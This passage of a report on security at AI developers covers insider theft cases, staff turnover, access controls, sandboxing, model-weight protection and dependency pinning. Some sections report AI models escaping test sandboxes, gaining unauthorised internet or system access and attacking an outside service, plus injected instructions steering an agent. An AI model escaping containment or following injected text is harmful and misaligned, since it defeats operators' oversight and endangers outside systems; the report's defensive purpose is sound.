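Zeki's ratios are for 2025, except DeepMind's, which is for the third quarter of 2026. That quarter had not ended when Zeki compiled its data in August. DeepMind's ratio was about 12 in the second quarter of 2023. SignalFire's figure for Meta covers the whole company, because LinkedIn doesn't list its AI division separately.

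The two sources can be compared roughly. If a company's headcount grows steadily by a factor of *G* each year, and *r* people join for each one who leaves, the yearly leaving rate is:

ln(G) / (r − 1)

For Anthropic this gives ln(2.52)/21, or about 4%, and for OpenAI ln(1.97)/4.7, or about 14%. SignalFire's two-year figures imply that Anthropic lost about 11% of these employees a year and OpenAI about 18%. Both sources show people leaving OpenAI faster than Anthropic, but they cover different years and jobs, and Zeki's growth rates are averages over several years, so the figures would match exactly only by coincidence. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) points out that small headcounts and short histories also make retention at the newer companies hard to judge.

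Neither source separately counts people with sensitive access. Zeki's figures come closest because they cover researchers and machine-learning engineers, who often work with weights and training code. But they leave out managers and executives, and Zeki's list of roles doesn't mention system administrators, who may have the widest access. SignalFire's figures include salespeople and recruiters.

Growth rates matter more for access than leaving rates do, because a fast-growing company has to decide what access to give far more often than it has to take access away. If a company's technical staff grows by 152% in a year, people who were there a year ago make up at most 40% (1/2.52) of today's staff, so at least 60% are new. The new share is at least 49% at OpenAI and at least 21% at DeepMind.

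Total headcounts give an idea of the scale. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on September 30, 2026, according to a registration filing cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Mint's *AI boom?* reports that OpenAI planned to grow from 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of 2026, citing two unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times.

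A company of 5,300 people that loses 11% of its staff a year loses about 1.6 people a day. The average number of leavers' accounts still open is daily departures multiplied by the days each account stays open. If the company takes 30 days to close an account, about 48 are open at any time, and if it takes one day, fewer than two are.

An account that DeepMind forgets to close could easily belong to someone who now works for a competitor. Zeki found that of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

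Turnover figures leave out moves inside a company, which may be just as common. Nolan cites a Financial Times report that DeepMind had reassigned most of the AlphaFold2 paper's authors within a year, to projects ranging from its Gemini models to nuclear fusion. AlphaFold2 predicts the shapes of proteins, so few of those people would still need all their old access. Some people who leave a company also come back. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) repeats a report that Weng, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines, was rejoining OpenAI. If a company reactivates a returning employee's old account, it may restore permissions that nobody has reviewed for years.

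### Linwei Ding and Google

The best-documented theft by an AI company's employee happened while he still worked there. Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019 and gave him access to confidential information about the data centres where it trains AI models. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that he uploaded files to a personal Google Cloud account from May 21, 2022 until May 2, 2023, and downloaded the material to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he left.

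Prosecutors spoke of more than 500 files at the trial, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, while a later version of the indictment alleged more than 1,000. Over 346 days, that averages between one and three files a day. An alarm for unusually large transfers could easily miss this.

Meanwhile, prosecutors said, a Chinese start-up offered him a job as chief technology officer, and he founded another company in China, Zhisuan, without telling Google about either. They also alleged that an intern used his badge while he was in China to make it look as if he was at the office. The badge system recorded only where the card was, so its records were weaker evidence of his presence than they seemed.

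In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. On August 20 Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions but left the theft convictions in place, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. He found that the evidence did not prove Ding had such intent or knowledge when he copied the files.

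On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. He must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities with ties to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). The sanctions are a government decision, so they don't restore the espionage convictions. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

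The files had left Google's network at least seven months before Ding's last day, so closing his account that day would not have stopped the theft. A review of his final weeks might have caught the download, but only if it covered his personal cloud account. Google had a better chance of stopping him in 2022, by limiting which files he could open or blocking uploads to personal accounts.

### xAI's claims against former employees

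In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, filed a civil suit against its former engineer Xuechen Li. According to The Deep Dive's *xAI Seeks Emergency Order to Block Ex-Employee From Starting at OpenAI*, xAI alleges that Li, one of its first 20 employees, had broad access and copied confidential information about its Grok chatbot to personal devices on July 25, 2025, days before he resigned to join OpenAI. xAI also alleges that he admitted taking its entire source code, according to heise online's *No plausible claim*.

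On September 2, 2025, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California signed the *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025). It gave Li three business days to hand over his personal devices and online storage for examination, along with the passwords. It also barred him from work on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its confidential information. The judge found enough evidence for temporary measures, which require much less than proof that Li stole anything. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that there was also a criminal investigation, and that Li's lawyer objected that parts of the order could force Li to incriminate himself.

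xAI then sued OpenAI itself, accusing it of poaching staff to obtain trade secrets, and lost. Judge Lin dismissed the case in February 2026, while noting that xAI might have claims against "a couple of its former employees". She dismissed an amended version on June 15. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports her finding that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take secrets. This dismissal is final in her court, as Engadget's *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out* explains, and xAI can't file the suit again. The ruling is about OpenAI's conduct and leaves open whether Li took the files.

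If xAI's account is right, Li copied the files before he resigned, so steps that begin when someone gives notice would have started too late. The restraining order also shows that a company can do little by itself once its files may be on private devices. xAI could close Li's work account itself, but it needed a court to get access to his phone and private email.

### Applicants with false identities, and contractors

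Someone who gets a job under a false name receives the same access as any other new employee. In June 2025 the US Department of Justice described a scheme in which North Korean workers used stolen identities to get remote jobs at more than 100 American companies. Helpers in the United States kept the company laptops at home and connected them to the internet, so the workers seemed to be in the country. A participant abroad gained access to technical files at one victim, a Californian defence contractor. The contractor develops AI-powered military equipment, so the case is only indirect evidence of the risk to developers of large language models.

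Fast hiring makes a company more likely to hire an impostor. Suppose that one in 10,000 successful applicants is an impostor. A company that hires 3,500 people, the net increase in OpenAI's reported plan, then has a 1 − 0.9999^3,500 chance of hiring at least one, or about 30%. At an assumed rate of one in 1,000, the chance is 97%. A company can lower the rate by meeting each new employee in person and checking an identity document before handing over a laptop, but this requires travel and delays remote hires. It can also withhold the most sensitive access from new employees for the first few months, though if most staff are new, this would leave a lot of work to a few people.

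Contractors raise a different problem, because the company often doesn't know when their workers leave. If a technician at the appliance maker's repair contractor resigns, the contractor's personnel office finds out, but the appliance maker may not, and it may keep his account open for years. Accounts for outside workers should therefore expire after a month or two unless someone at the company renews them.

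### Controls and their costs

When an employee leaves, the personnel department can enter a departure date, and the identity provider, the service that checks sign-ins for the company's programs, automatically closes the person's account on that date. This can cut the delay in closing accounts from weeks to minutes. It works only for programs connected to the identity provider, so someone still has to connect old test servers and outside services one by one. The company also has to move scheduled jobs and agents from personal accounts to team accounts, each with a named owner. Otherwise, when an employee whose account runs them leaves, it will have to choose between an outage and an open account. An engineer's holiday is a good time to suspend her account and see what breaks.

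Short-lived credentials limit the harm when a company fails to remove all of someone's access. If every key expires after 12 hours, a forgotten copy is useless by the next day. But a training run may last for weeks, so the program that runs it needs permission to request new keys, and an intruder who controls that program can request them too. If the service that issues the keys fails for a day, work also stops across the company.

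At the exit interview, the company can collect devices, replace shared keys and ask about files on personal accounts. These steps mostly help with honest people who have forgotten what they have. If someone keeps material dishonestly, a signed list of what they returned may help the company in court.

**Changing teams.** In an access review, managers remove permissions their staff no longer need. Suppose each of 5,300 employees has 40 permissions and a manager spends 30 seconds on each. One review then takes about 1,770 hours, and four a year take nearly the full working time of four employees. Managers in a hurry will probably approve everything. A company gets more from having managers review only access to weights, customer data and release systems, and having a program remove any other permission left unused for 60 days. Some people will then have to ask again for access they need once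 a year.

Removing old access does little against someone like Ding, who was still employed and allowed to open the files he took. Separation of duties divides a risky task so that no one person can complete it. For example, the engineers who train a model might be barred from exporting its weights, and those who manage exports from changing the training code. Requiring two people to approve every export has a similar effect.

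The protection from two-person approval depends on how carefully the second person reads each request. If that person approves three requests in ten without reading them, a thief who tries once has at least a 30% chance of being approved. Reviewers' attention is also getting scarcer. Wilmers and colleagues found that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Two-person approval therefore suits rare actions, such as copying a full set of weights, much better than daily ones.

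### Slower research and fewer whistleblowers

Compartments make researchers' work harder. When a training run fails, the cause may lie in the data, the code or the machines, and an engineer who can see only one of the three needs colleagues to check the other two. Tight compartments could even make the code less secure, by hiding flaws that depend on distant parts of it.

Secrecy may also drive people away. Nolan reports that DeepMind's loss of staff coincided with stricter rules on publishing research, which Zeki's researchers think may have made the laboratory less attractive. Higher pay elsewhere, shares in rivals and frustration inside Google are other possible explanations, and limits on publication differ from limits on what colleagues can see. But if a security control makes more people leave, there are more departures to secure.

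Compartments, however, are the only one of these controls that limits what departing staff know. Judge Lin reasoned that asking a new employee about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). A company therefore can't count on the courts to stop a rival from asking. Compartments slow researchers down, which is easiest to justify for the few valuable things that most of them seldom need to copy, such as complete weights. For ordinary code and experiment results, access that engineers can get within minutes and that expires the same evening slows them down much less than compartments do.

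Monitoring is harder to defend because, to notice someone who copies three files a day, a company needs alarms so sensitive that they also go off for innocent people. If the alarm wrongly flags 1% of 5,300 employees each day, investigators get 53 false alarms a day and can easily miss a real thief among them.

One of those innocent people may be an employee who has found that a model failed a safety test and wants to show the results to a regulator. Her activity in the logs looks just like a thief's. US trade-secret law protects people who disclose secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime, but it can't stop a manager from seeing the alert before she reports. If she expects that, she may not report the failure, and nobody can count how often this happens.

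A company can reduce this conflict by monitoring the movement of weights and large amounts of code, but not messages or single documents. It can also send alerts to investigators who don't report to the employee's own managers, and let staff contact a regulator through a channel it doesn't log. Narrower monitoring would be more likely to miss a thief who takes a few documents at a time, so the company has to rely more on limiting what each person can open.

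## Whether competition makes these effects compound

Reviewing permissions and checking new dependencies take time, and a developer that is racing a rival to release a model has less time to spare. The argument that competition makes the problems of growth, code change and turnover compound has three steps:

1. Competition pushes developers to release models and hire people faster.
2. The faster pace adds components, changes code and moves people.
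3. Together, these changes raise the risk by more than the sum of their separate effects.

### Pressure to hire and release quickly

Competition for staff is easy to observe. From April 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, personally courted researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other laboratories, and within months Meta had hired more than 50 specialists, some of them from rival companies. Its reorganisation that August then unsettled its own teams. Quartz's *Meta said to be pausing its very expensive AI hiring spree* describes reports that Meta froze most hiring in its AI unit, barred staff from moving between teams and split the unit into four, and that several members of a team it had dismantled left the company.

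AI companies are under pressure to release quickly because their competitors are close behind. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the leading US developers are often only a few months apart (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). A company with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it by delaying a release six weeks for security work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls commercial competition that drives a race to the bottom "very real".

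Developers would probably be speeding up even without rivals. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models now produce most of the code at major AI companies. Nobody can observe the same company without competitors, so it is hard to tell how much of its pace comes from competition.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about competition and 23 other AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read each other's reasons and can then change their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Each expert rated the severity of risks in their own field over the next five years, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

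Competitive dynamics averaged 3.49, tied at the top of the list with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. The experts gave them a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The estimate fell to about 7% if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective measures.

The experts rated how bad the results of competition would be. Their ratings don't test whether competition makes systems less safe, because the definition they received already said that racing increases the risk of unsafe releases. Saeri and colleagues also warn that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that worried people may be more likely to volunteer for such a survey.

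The experts' anonymous comments are opinions, and they differ. One wrote that the "attack surface expands faster than hardening". Another thought developers could easily make the race less intense, for example by jointly owning an insurance company that sets minimum safety standards.

### When defences fall behind

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had concluded by early April 2026 that "our exposure was growing faster than our defenses". The document gives three reasons: the company's new model was valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, its staff used more AI agents than its access controls could handle, and new infrastructure was arriving quickly. It does not cite competition as a reason, so this admission is better evidence that speed increases exposure than that competition causes the speed.

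The same thing happened with Anthropic's reinforcement-learning environments, which are automatically scored practice tasks for training models. By spring the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. Staff had to judge every one that the automatic checks flagged, and faults began to appear faster than people could filter or fix them. Some training runs accidentally used the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide its thinking. Engineers traced this to misconfigurations and found other problems caused by "messy code accumulating over time".

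Most of these faults affect what a model learns and don't let an outsider in. But a security team that receives more warnings than it can check has the same difficulty. If its reviewers can check 100 warnings a week, they keep up when 90 arrive, but when 120 arrive the backlog grows by 20 a week. After ten weeks, a new warning waits about two weeks behind 200 others. The number of warnings has risen by a third, and each flaw also stays open longer. The effects of faster work therefore compound once warnings arrive faster than reviewers can check them, even if nobody leaves.

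Some problems at Anthropic lasted for months. In 2026 its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. In a letter to the company, the office of US Rep. Casar notes that the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began to review its test records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits had not warned of such behaviour. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes another problem, which lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. These cases show that a fast-growing developer can miss a problem for a long time, but they do not show that it would have found the problem sooner at a slower pace.

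### Which problems add and which multiply

Problems compound when their total risk exceeds the sum of their separate risks. This can happen only if one problem makes another more likely or more harmful, or keeps it open longer. If the problems are independent, their total risk is never more than the sum, by the earlier formula for compromised packages.

Suppose an engineer at the appliance maker adds a package that reads text from photographs of receipts. She is responsible for it, and nobody else follows its security notices. She leaves while the company is releasing a new version of the support assistant every week.

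One measure of the exposure is flaw-days, the number of exploitable flaws in a year multiplied by the days each stays open. Assume the package has two such flaws a year. While the owner is there, she removes each within 10 days. After she leaves, each stays open for 90 days, until routine maintenance fixes it. That delay is close to the 88-day median that Hasan and colleagues found for projects adopting fixes after disclosure. Frequent releases add three flaws a year to the company's own code, and other engineers fix each within 10 days.

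| Situation | Calculation | Flaw-days a year |
|---|---|---|
| New dependency only | 2 × 10 | 20 |
| Owner's departure only | 0 × 90 | 0 |
| Frequent releases only | 3 × 10 | 30 |
| Dependency and frequent releases | 20 + 30 | 50 |
| Departure and frequent releases | 0 + 30 | 30 |
| Dependency and departure | 2 × 90 | 180 |
| All three | 180 + 30 | 210 |

Separately, the three changes produce a total of 50 flaw-days, but together they produce 210. The whole excess comes from combining the dependency with the departure, because the dependency brings in flaws that stay open once the owner has left. Frequent releases account for only 30 of the 210.

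Frequent releases could also shorten or lengthen the 90-day delay. If the team updates all its packages in one release each month, a fix waits about 15 days on average, and the total for all three falls to 60. Frequent releases then undo most of the harm from the departure, although automatic updates might bring in a malicious version. If releases keep the engineers so busy that routine maintenance slips to 150 days, the total rises to 330.

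All three together do the most harm when someone has to find the cause of a problem. Suppose an update to the package makes it send customers' receipts to an unknown address. The owner knows that the package should never use the internet, so she suspects it at once. If she has left, her colleagues have to check the *n* recent changes one by one. At one a day in random order, they find the update after (*n* + 1)/2 days on average. That is 1.5 days for two changes and 10.5 days for twenty, so frequent releases delay detection here, but only because the owner has left.

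None of the studies of code and turnover discussed above measures such an interaction. Shin and colleagues' combined models did not clearly beat their best single measures, as they might have if the effects compounded strongly. This is weak evidence against compounding, because the measures overlap. Saeri and colleagues' experts rated each risk separately and did not estimate the chance of several happening together, so their ratings don't settle the question either.

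A developer could use its own records to test whether the effects compound. It would group its dependencies by whether the owner had left and how often the surrounding code changed, then compare how long known flaws stayed open in each group. If losing an owner added 20 days where the code rarely changed and 80 days where it changed often, the effects would be compounding. The developer would also have to check that engineers had not left because the component already had problems.

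### How competition and growth can help security

Competition can also reward good practice. Amodei asks employees who joined Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices to say so to the companies they turned down. He writes that other companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this, and customers sometimes have a similar effect. For example, a company that wants a support assistant has good reason to avoid a supplier that leaked a previous customer's orders.

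Amodei's evidence is his own experience, and he has an interest in the conclusion. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company racing to lead by example also makes its rivals race. Candidates may also praise a practice mainly to get the job, which would mislead other companies about its importance.

Investors don't always punish caution. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic's shares were up 8% around its announcement in November that it would delay its next model. One price movement is weak evidence, especially since the company had gone public less than two weeks earlier and its value had already fallen from $2 trillion to about $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

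Growth also pays for security staff. When Anthropic saw that its defences were falling behind, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. That is about 3% of the 5,300 people it employed in September, and presumably a larger share in April, when it had fewer staff. A start-up with ten engineers has no comparable pool of people to reassign.

With new staff and money, a company can replace unsafe designs. Anthropic retired old infrastructure configurations and shared internal services. Mathur reports that the company is also replacing outside packages with its own software, partly written by its Claude models. This removes suppliers that an attacker could compromise. But the replacements are new code, which usually contains more undiscovered flaws than old code, and no outside users will help find those flaws. If few engineers know the replacements well, Anthropic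 will also depend more on those engineers staying.

Slowing down helps if the developer uses the time to find and remove flaws. It doesn't automatically make an organisation safer, because flaws can survive in code for years, and an organisation that rarely updates its software keeps flaws that others have already fixed.

### What developers did with the pauses of 2026

Anthropic began transferring engineers in early April, months before it discovered the test incidents. It also paused most work on new product features and required each team to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work. Most teams had done so by early summer. Anthropic says fewer people and programs now have standing access to model weights or customer data, and its computing clusters block outgoing traffic unless someone allows it.

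Moving 150 engineers creates some of the same problems as turnover because it takes them away from code they know. Since most feature work stopped at the same time, their old code probably changed little while they were away. The company may therefore have avoided releasing frequent changes to code whose owners were absent.

Also in April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments and put those back into use only after repairs. In the earlier example, a four-week freeze would let reviewers clear 400 warnings, which is 20 weeks of growth in the backlog. But if warnings then return to 120 a week and reviewers can still check only 100, the backlog will grow again. Any lasting benefit must come from changes that remain after the freeze, such as Anthropic's new rule that every environment must follow an agreed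 specification. The company admits that reviewers still wrongly dismissed some warnings as false alarms.

The spring effort also didn't cover evaluations, especially those run by outside companies, which is where the July disclosures came from. Even when a pause gives people time for security work, they can't fix problems they aren't looking for.

OpenAI had a similar experience. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported that OpenAI's models escaped a sealed test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, and that a pause followed in August. On September 20, another model, still in training, used a configuration mistake to get around network restrictions and gain limited internet access, so the August pause had evidently not led OpenAI to find every way its models could get out.

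IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI also described a new control that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The control limits the damage after someone notices a problem but doesn't help anyone notice it sooner.

On November 30 Anthropic announced that it would start training its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the company may wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by then. Amodei says no incident prompted the decision. Mathur says the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

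Anthropic also says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Outsiders can't tell whether the company's exposure has fallen without knowing how serious the issues were, how many remain and how quickly new ones appear. Delaying one model doesn't stop engineers from changing other code, so new flaws keep appearing while the extra staff fix old ones.

The developers reported all these results themselves, and their statements include no outside measurement of how many flaws were open, or for how long, before and after a pause. Anthropic planned an independent review of its test incidents with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Amodei says outside evaluators with employee-like access have begun work at the company. These evaluators could measure how long known flaws stay open during the delay and again after training resumes, when the company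 will be under pressure to make up the six lost weeks.

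## How teams limit components, check dependencies and control change

A developer that delays a model to work on security can use the time to remove components, limit what they can access, verify where they came from, or check each change before release. Removing a component is the most thorough option, because nobody has to patch, monitor or understand it afterward.

### Removing what nobody uses

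The easiest components to remove are packages that a program no longer needs. *PyTrim* (Karakatsanis, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that installs a Python project in isolation, works out which packages its code never uses, and deletes them from the project's dependency lists. One project, softlayer-python, had stopped using a table-drawing package in 2022 but still named it in four configuration files. The tool found unused packages in 39 of 971 open-source projects (4%), and the maintainers of 14 had accepted the removal when the paper was written. At that rate, most teams would gain little from using the tool.

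Containers hold much more unused material. For *Machine Learning Systems are Bloated and Vulnerable*, Zhang, Ahmed and colleagues (2022) recorded which files 15 machine-learning containers opened while they trained, tuned or served a model, then deleted the rest. The unused files took up as much as 80% of a container and accounted for 66% to 99% of its known vulnerabilities. The containers date from 2020 to 2022, so current ones may differ.

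These percentages overstate the gain in security, because an outsider usually can't exploit a flaw in a file that the program never opens. But removing such files does take away tools that an intruder could use after getting in, and it shortens the list of warnings the team has to assess.

A team may remove something it needs. Zhang and colleagues also tried DockerSlim, which broke the containers by deleting graphics libraries that the models used. Cutting code out of a single program is harder still. Bilal, Zaffar and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Code Debloating with Ground Truth-based Evaluation*, trimmed 11 programs by hand and compared the results with those of automated tools. They cut the web server nginx by hand from 80,357 lines to 34,956 while keeping its ability to serve static files. Tools that relied on test runs removed up to 94% of the code that should have stayed. They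 often deleted error handling, which tests rarely trigger, and locks that stop parallel tasks from interfering with each other, so a trimmed program could contain new flaws. Tools that analysed the code without running it kept many functions that the program no longer needed.

Most teams should therefore switch off features and uninstall whole packages, and leave the remaining code alone. For example, a server that runs a text-only model doesn't need to accept images or video. A team can also replace a small package with its own code. *Stdlib or Third-Party?* found that a language model produced working replacements for simple modules in one or two attempts, but needed an engineer's design for whole subsystems. Replacing a package leaves the team with one fewer supplier, but the team then has to find the flaws in the new code on its own.

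### Keeping build steps away from credentials

Most steps in a build pipeline don't need permission to publish. In an isolated pipeline, each step runs on its own temporary machine, and only the publishing step has the publishing token. That step starts last, receives the finished file and runs no outside tools. A compromised scanner in another step, like the one behind LiteLLM's March attack, therefore has no token to steal.

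The team can also stop storing a token. With PyPI's Trusted Publishers system, the build service sends PyPI signed proof of which workflow is running, and PyPI returns a token that soon expires. Both projects hit in that campaign, LiteLLM and the telephone-services package Telnyx, have since adopted it. A thief can't use such a token weeks later, but malicious code inside the publishing step could use it immediately. PyPI's incident report on LiteLLM therefore also recommends that a person approve each release. Approval didn't prevent the October attack, because the attacker held tokens for both approvers.

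Isolation slows builds because the steps share less, and someone has to set up each handover between them. The evidence for isolation comes from reconstructing attacks such as the one in March, so it doesn't show how many other attacks isolation would prevent.

### Limiting what agents can reach

The principle of least privilege also applies to a model with tools. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, point out that text that is harmless in an isolated chatbot can be dangerous in an agent with permission to write to a database. They separate controls enforced by ordinary code, which can block a request however an attacker words it, from attempts to make the model itself resist manipulation.

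For example, the appliance maker can have the order tool pass the customer's own sign-in to the database, which then returns only that customer's orders. Instructions injected into a repair note might still lead the model to request a stranger's address, but the database would not return it. For the contractor's agent, the company can cap the price of a booking and ask the customer to confirm it. Like two-person approval, confirmation works best when it is limited to a few actions with serious consequences.

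An agent that runs code or browses the web needs a sandbox, a separate environment that limits what it can access. The team runs the agent on a machine with no stored credentials, lets it connect only to approved addresses, and deletes the machine after the task. Each restriction makes the agent less useful. If it can't reach a package registry, for example, it can't install a missing library. But every exception the team grants opens another way out of the sandbox.

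A sandbox can also fail without anyone noticing, as the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 showed. After each configuration change, a simple program inside the sandbox should try to reach a forbidden address and a forbidden file. If either attempt succeeds, the team learns that the sandbox is faulty before putting an agent in it. This test catches known mistakes with little effort, but a capable model may find a way out that nobody thought to test.

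### Protecting model weights

The best-known guide to protecting weights is RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues. It lists 38 ways to attack weights and defines five security levels by the attackers that a system should be able to stop:

| Level | Attackers the system should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
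| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking organisations |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those organisations |

The report recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, giving fewer people access, and protecting the programs that use the weights so that nobody can copy them that way. It also recommends hiring outside teams to simulate attacks. For the highest security level, it adds isolated networks and physical limits on how fast data can leave. The levels rest on expert judgement, so they are more useful for planning than for predicting whether a particular theft would succeed.

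Limits on the rate of outgoing data slow the theft of a model's weights, which are far larger than the answers the model normally sends. A model with a trillion weights of two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes. A thief could copy it in about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but would need 23 days at 1 megabyte per second, which gives investigators more time to notice. Compressing each weight to half a byte first would cut that to about six days. The same limit gives little protection to a small model of 14 gigabytes, which a thief could copy in under four hours. The limit also can't be too low, because a busy service sends out a lot of legitimate text.

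Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had begun blocking its systems' internet connections unless staff approved them. Together with the restrictions Anthropic reported in 2026, these accounts show that developers have adopted some of RAND's measures. They don't establish which level a developer has reached, because that depends on its weakest system.

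### Inventories of software and models

A team needs to know which components it uses before it can verify them. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of a program's components, with details such as their suppliers and versions. When someone publishes a flaw, an automated tool can search every SBOM for the affected version. Hasan and colleagues found that most of the delay in adopting a fix came before anyone proposed the update. Linking SBOMs to security notices could shorten that stage, but would still miss code that developers had pasted in from another project.

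Governments have recently agreed on what such lists should contain. In July, the US agency CISA and partners from many countries published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which replaces a US standard from 2021. The new guidance covers all software, including AI software and online services, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials*. The G7 (2026) had issued guidelines in May on the minimum contents of an inventory for AI systems. *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, says those guidelines will probably need to change as the technology develops.

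For AI systems, the hard part of a component inventory is filling it in. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) examined inventories generated for public models on Hugging Face, the main model-sharing site. The inventories had all the required structure but limited AI-specific information. Developers had often not documented a model's origin, training data or limitations in machine-readable form, so the tools that generate inventories could not include those details.

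Producing a list of components at every build takes almost no work once a team has set up the process. Recording what went into a model takes more, and the team has to do it during training because the details can't be reliably reconstructed later.

### Pinning exact versions

The most reliable way to pin dependencies is a lock file, which records the exact version of every package the software depends on, directly or indirectly, and a hash of each file. A hash is a short value calculated from a file's contents, and the installer rejects any file whose hash doesn't match the recorded one.

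Specifying a dependency by version number alone is less secure than also checking its hash. One release on PyPI can contain several files for different kinds of computer, so an attacker with a stolen token could add a malicious file to an old, trusted release. Willison (2026) reports that PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old. Hashes protect newer releases too, but PyPI's report warns that the common command `pip freeze` doesn't record them.

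Many teams still install whatever version is newest. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious LiteLLM releases in March and estimates that 40% to 50% of all LiteLLM installations had no pinned version. PyPI reports that 2 hours 32 minutes passed between upload and quarantine, while other accounts give about 40 minutes. The longer time is more plausible because 119,000 downloads in 40 minutes would be nearly 3,000 a minute, and LiteLLM normally had about 1,700 installations a minute. If PyPI's time is right, an unpinned pipeline that installed LiteLLM at ten random times that day had a 67% chance of fetching a malicious release, compared with 25% if the time was 40 minutes.

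Pinning only the packages a team chose itself may not help. In *Pinning Is Futile*, He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025) simulated a year of updates for JavaScript projects that use the npm registry. Pinning direct dependencies increased exposure to malicious updates in projects with at least 498 direct and transitive dependencies, which made up 26% of the GitHub repositories in their data. A pinned package can still request the newest versions of its own dependencies. npm can also install several versions of one package side by side, and pinning makes these duplicates more common, which probably explains the increase. Python's installer keeps only one version of each package per environment, so the result may not apply to most AI software.

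A lock file also pins the versions of transitive packages, but a package can't pass its lock file on to the programs that install it. Hao He and colleagues estimate that pinning inside 100 carefully chosen npm packages would reduce the average spread of a malicious update by nearly 30%. If packages could pass on all their pinned versions, the reduction could reach 75%. That would require a change to npm, which no single team can make.

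Agents can fetch unpinned code too. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration by SafeDep researchers in which an agent's add-on contained a harmless script that named an outside package without specifying a version. A reviewer would have found nothing wrong, because the malicious package didn't exist yet. The attacker could publish it later, and the script would install it on its next run. Pinning the version would prevent this with very little effort.

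Pinned versions go out of date, so a team with a lock file also needs a routine for installing fixes.

### Mirrors and waiting periods

A private mirror is a company's own copy of the packages it has approved. Build machines download only from the mirror, so they keep working when a public registry fails, and a malicious release can't reach them until someone copies it into the mirror. In October, LiteLLM's enterprise customers avoided the malicious release because they used a private registry. But someone has to copy in every fix, and an intruder who controls the mirror can reach every program built from it.

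Waiting periods before installing new package versions need less staff. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) cites William Woodruff's review of ten supply-chain attacks. Eight could have been used for less than a week, so a seven-day wait would have blocked them. The sample is small and favours attacks caught quickly, because researchers can't study the ones nobody has found.

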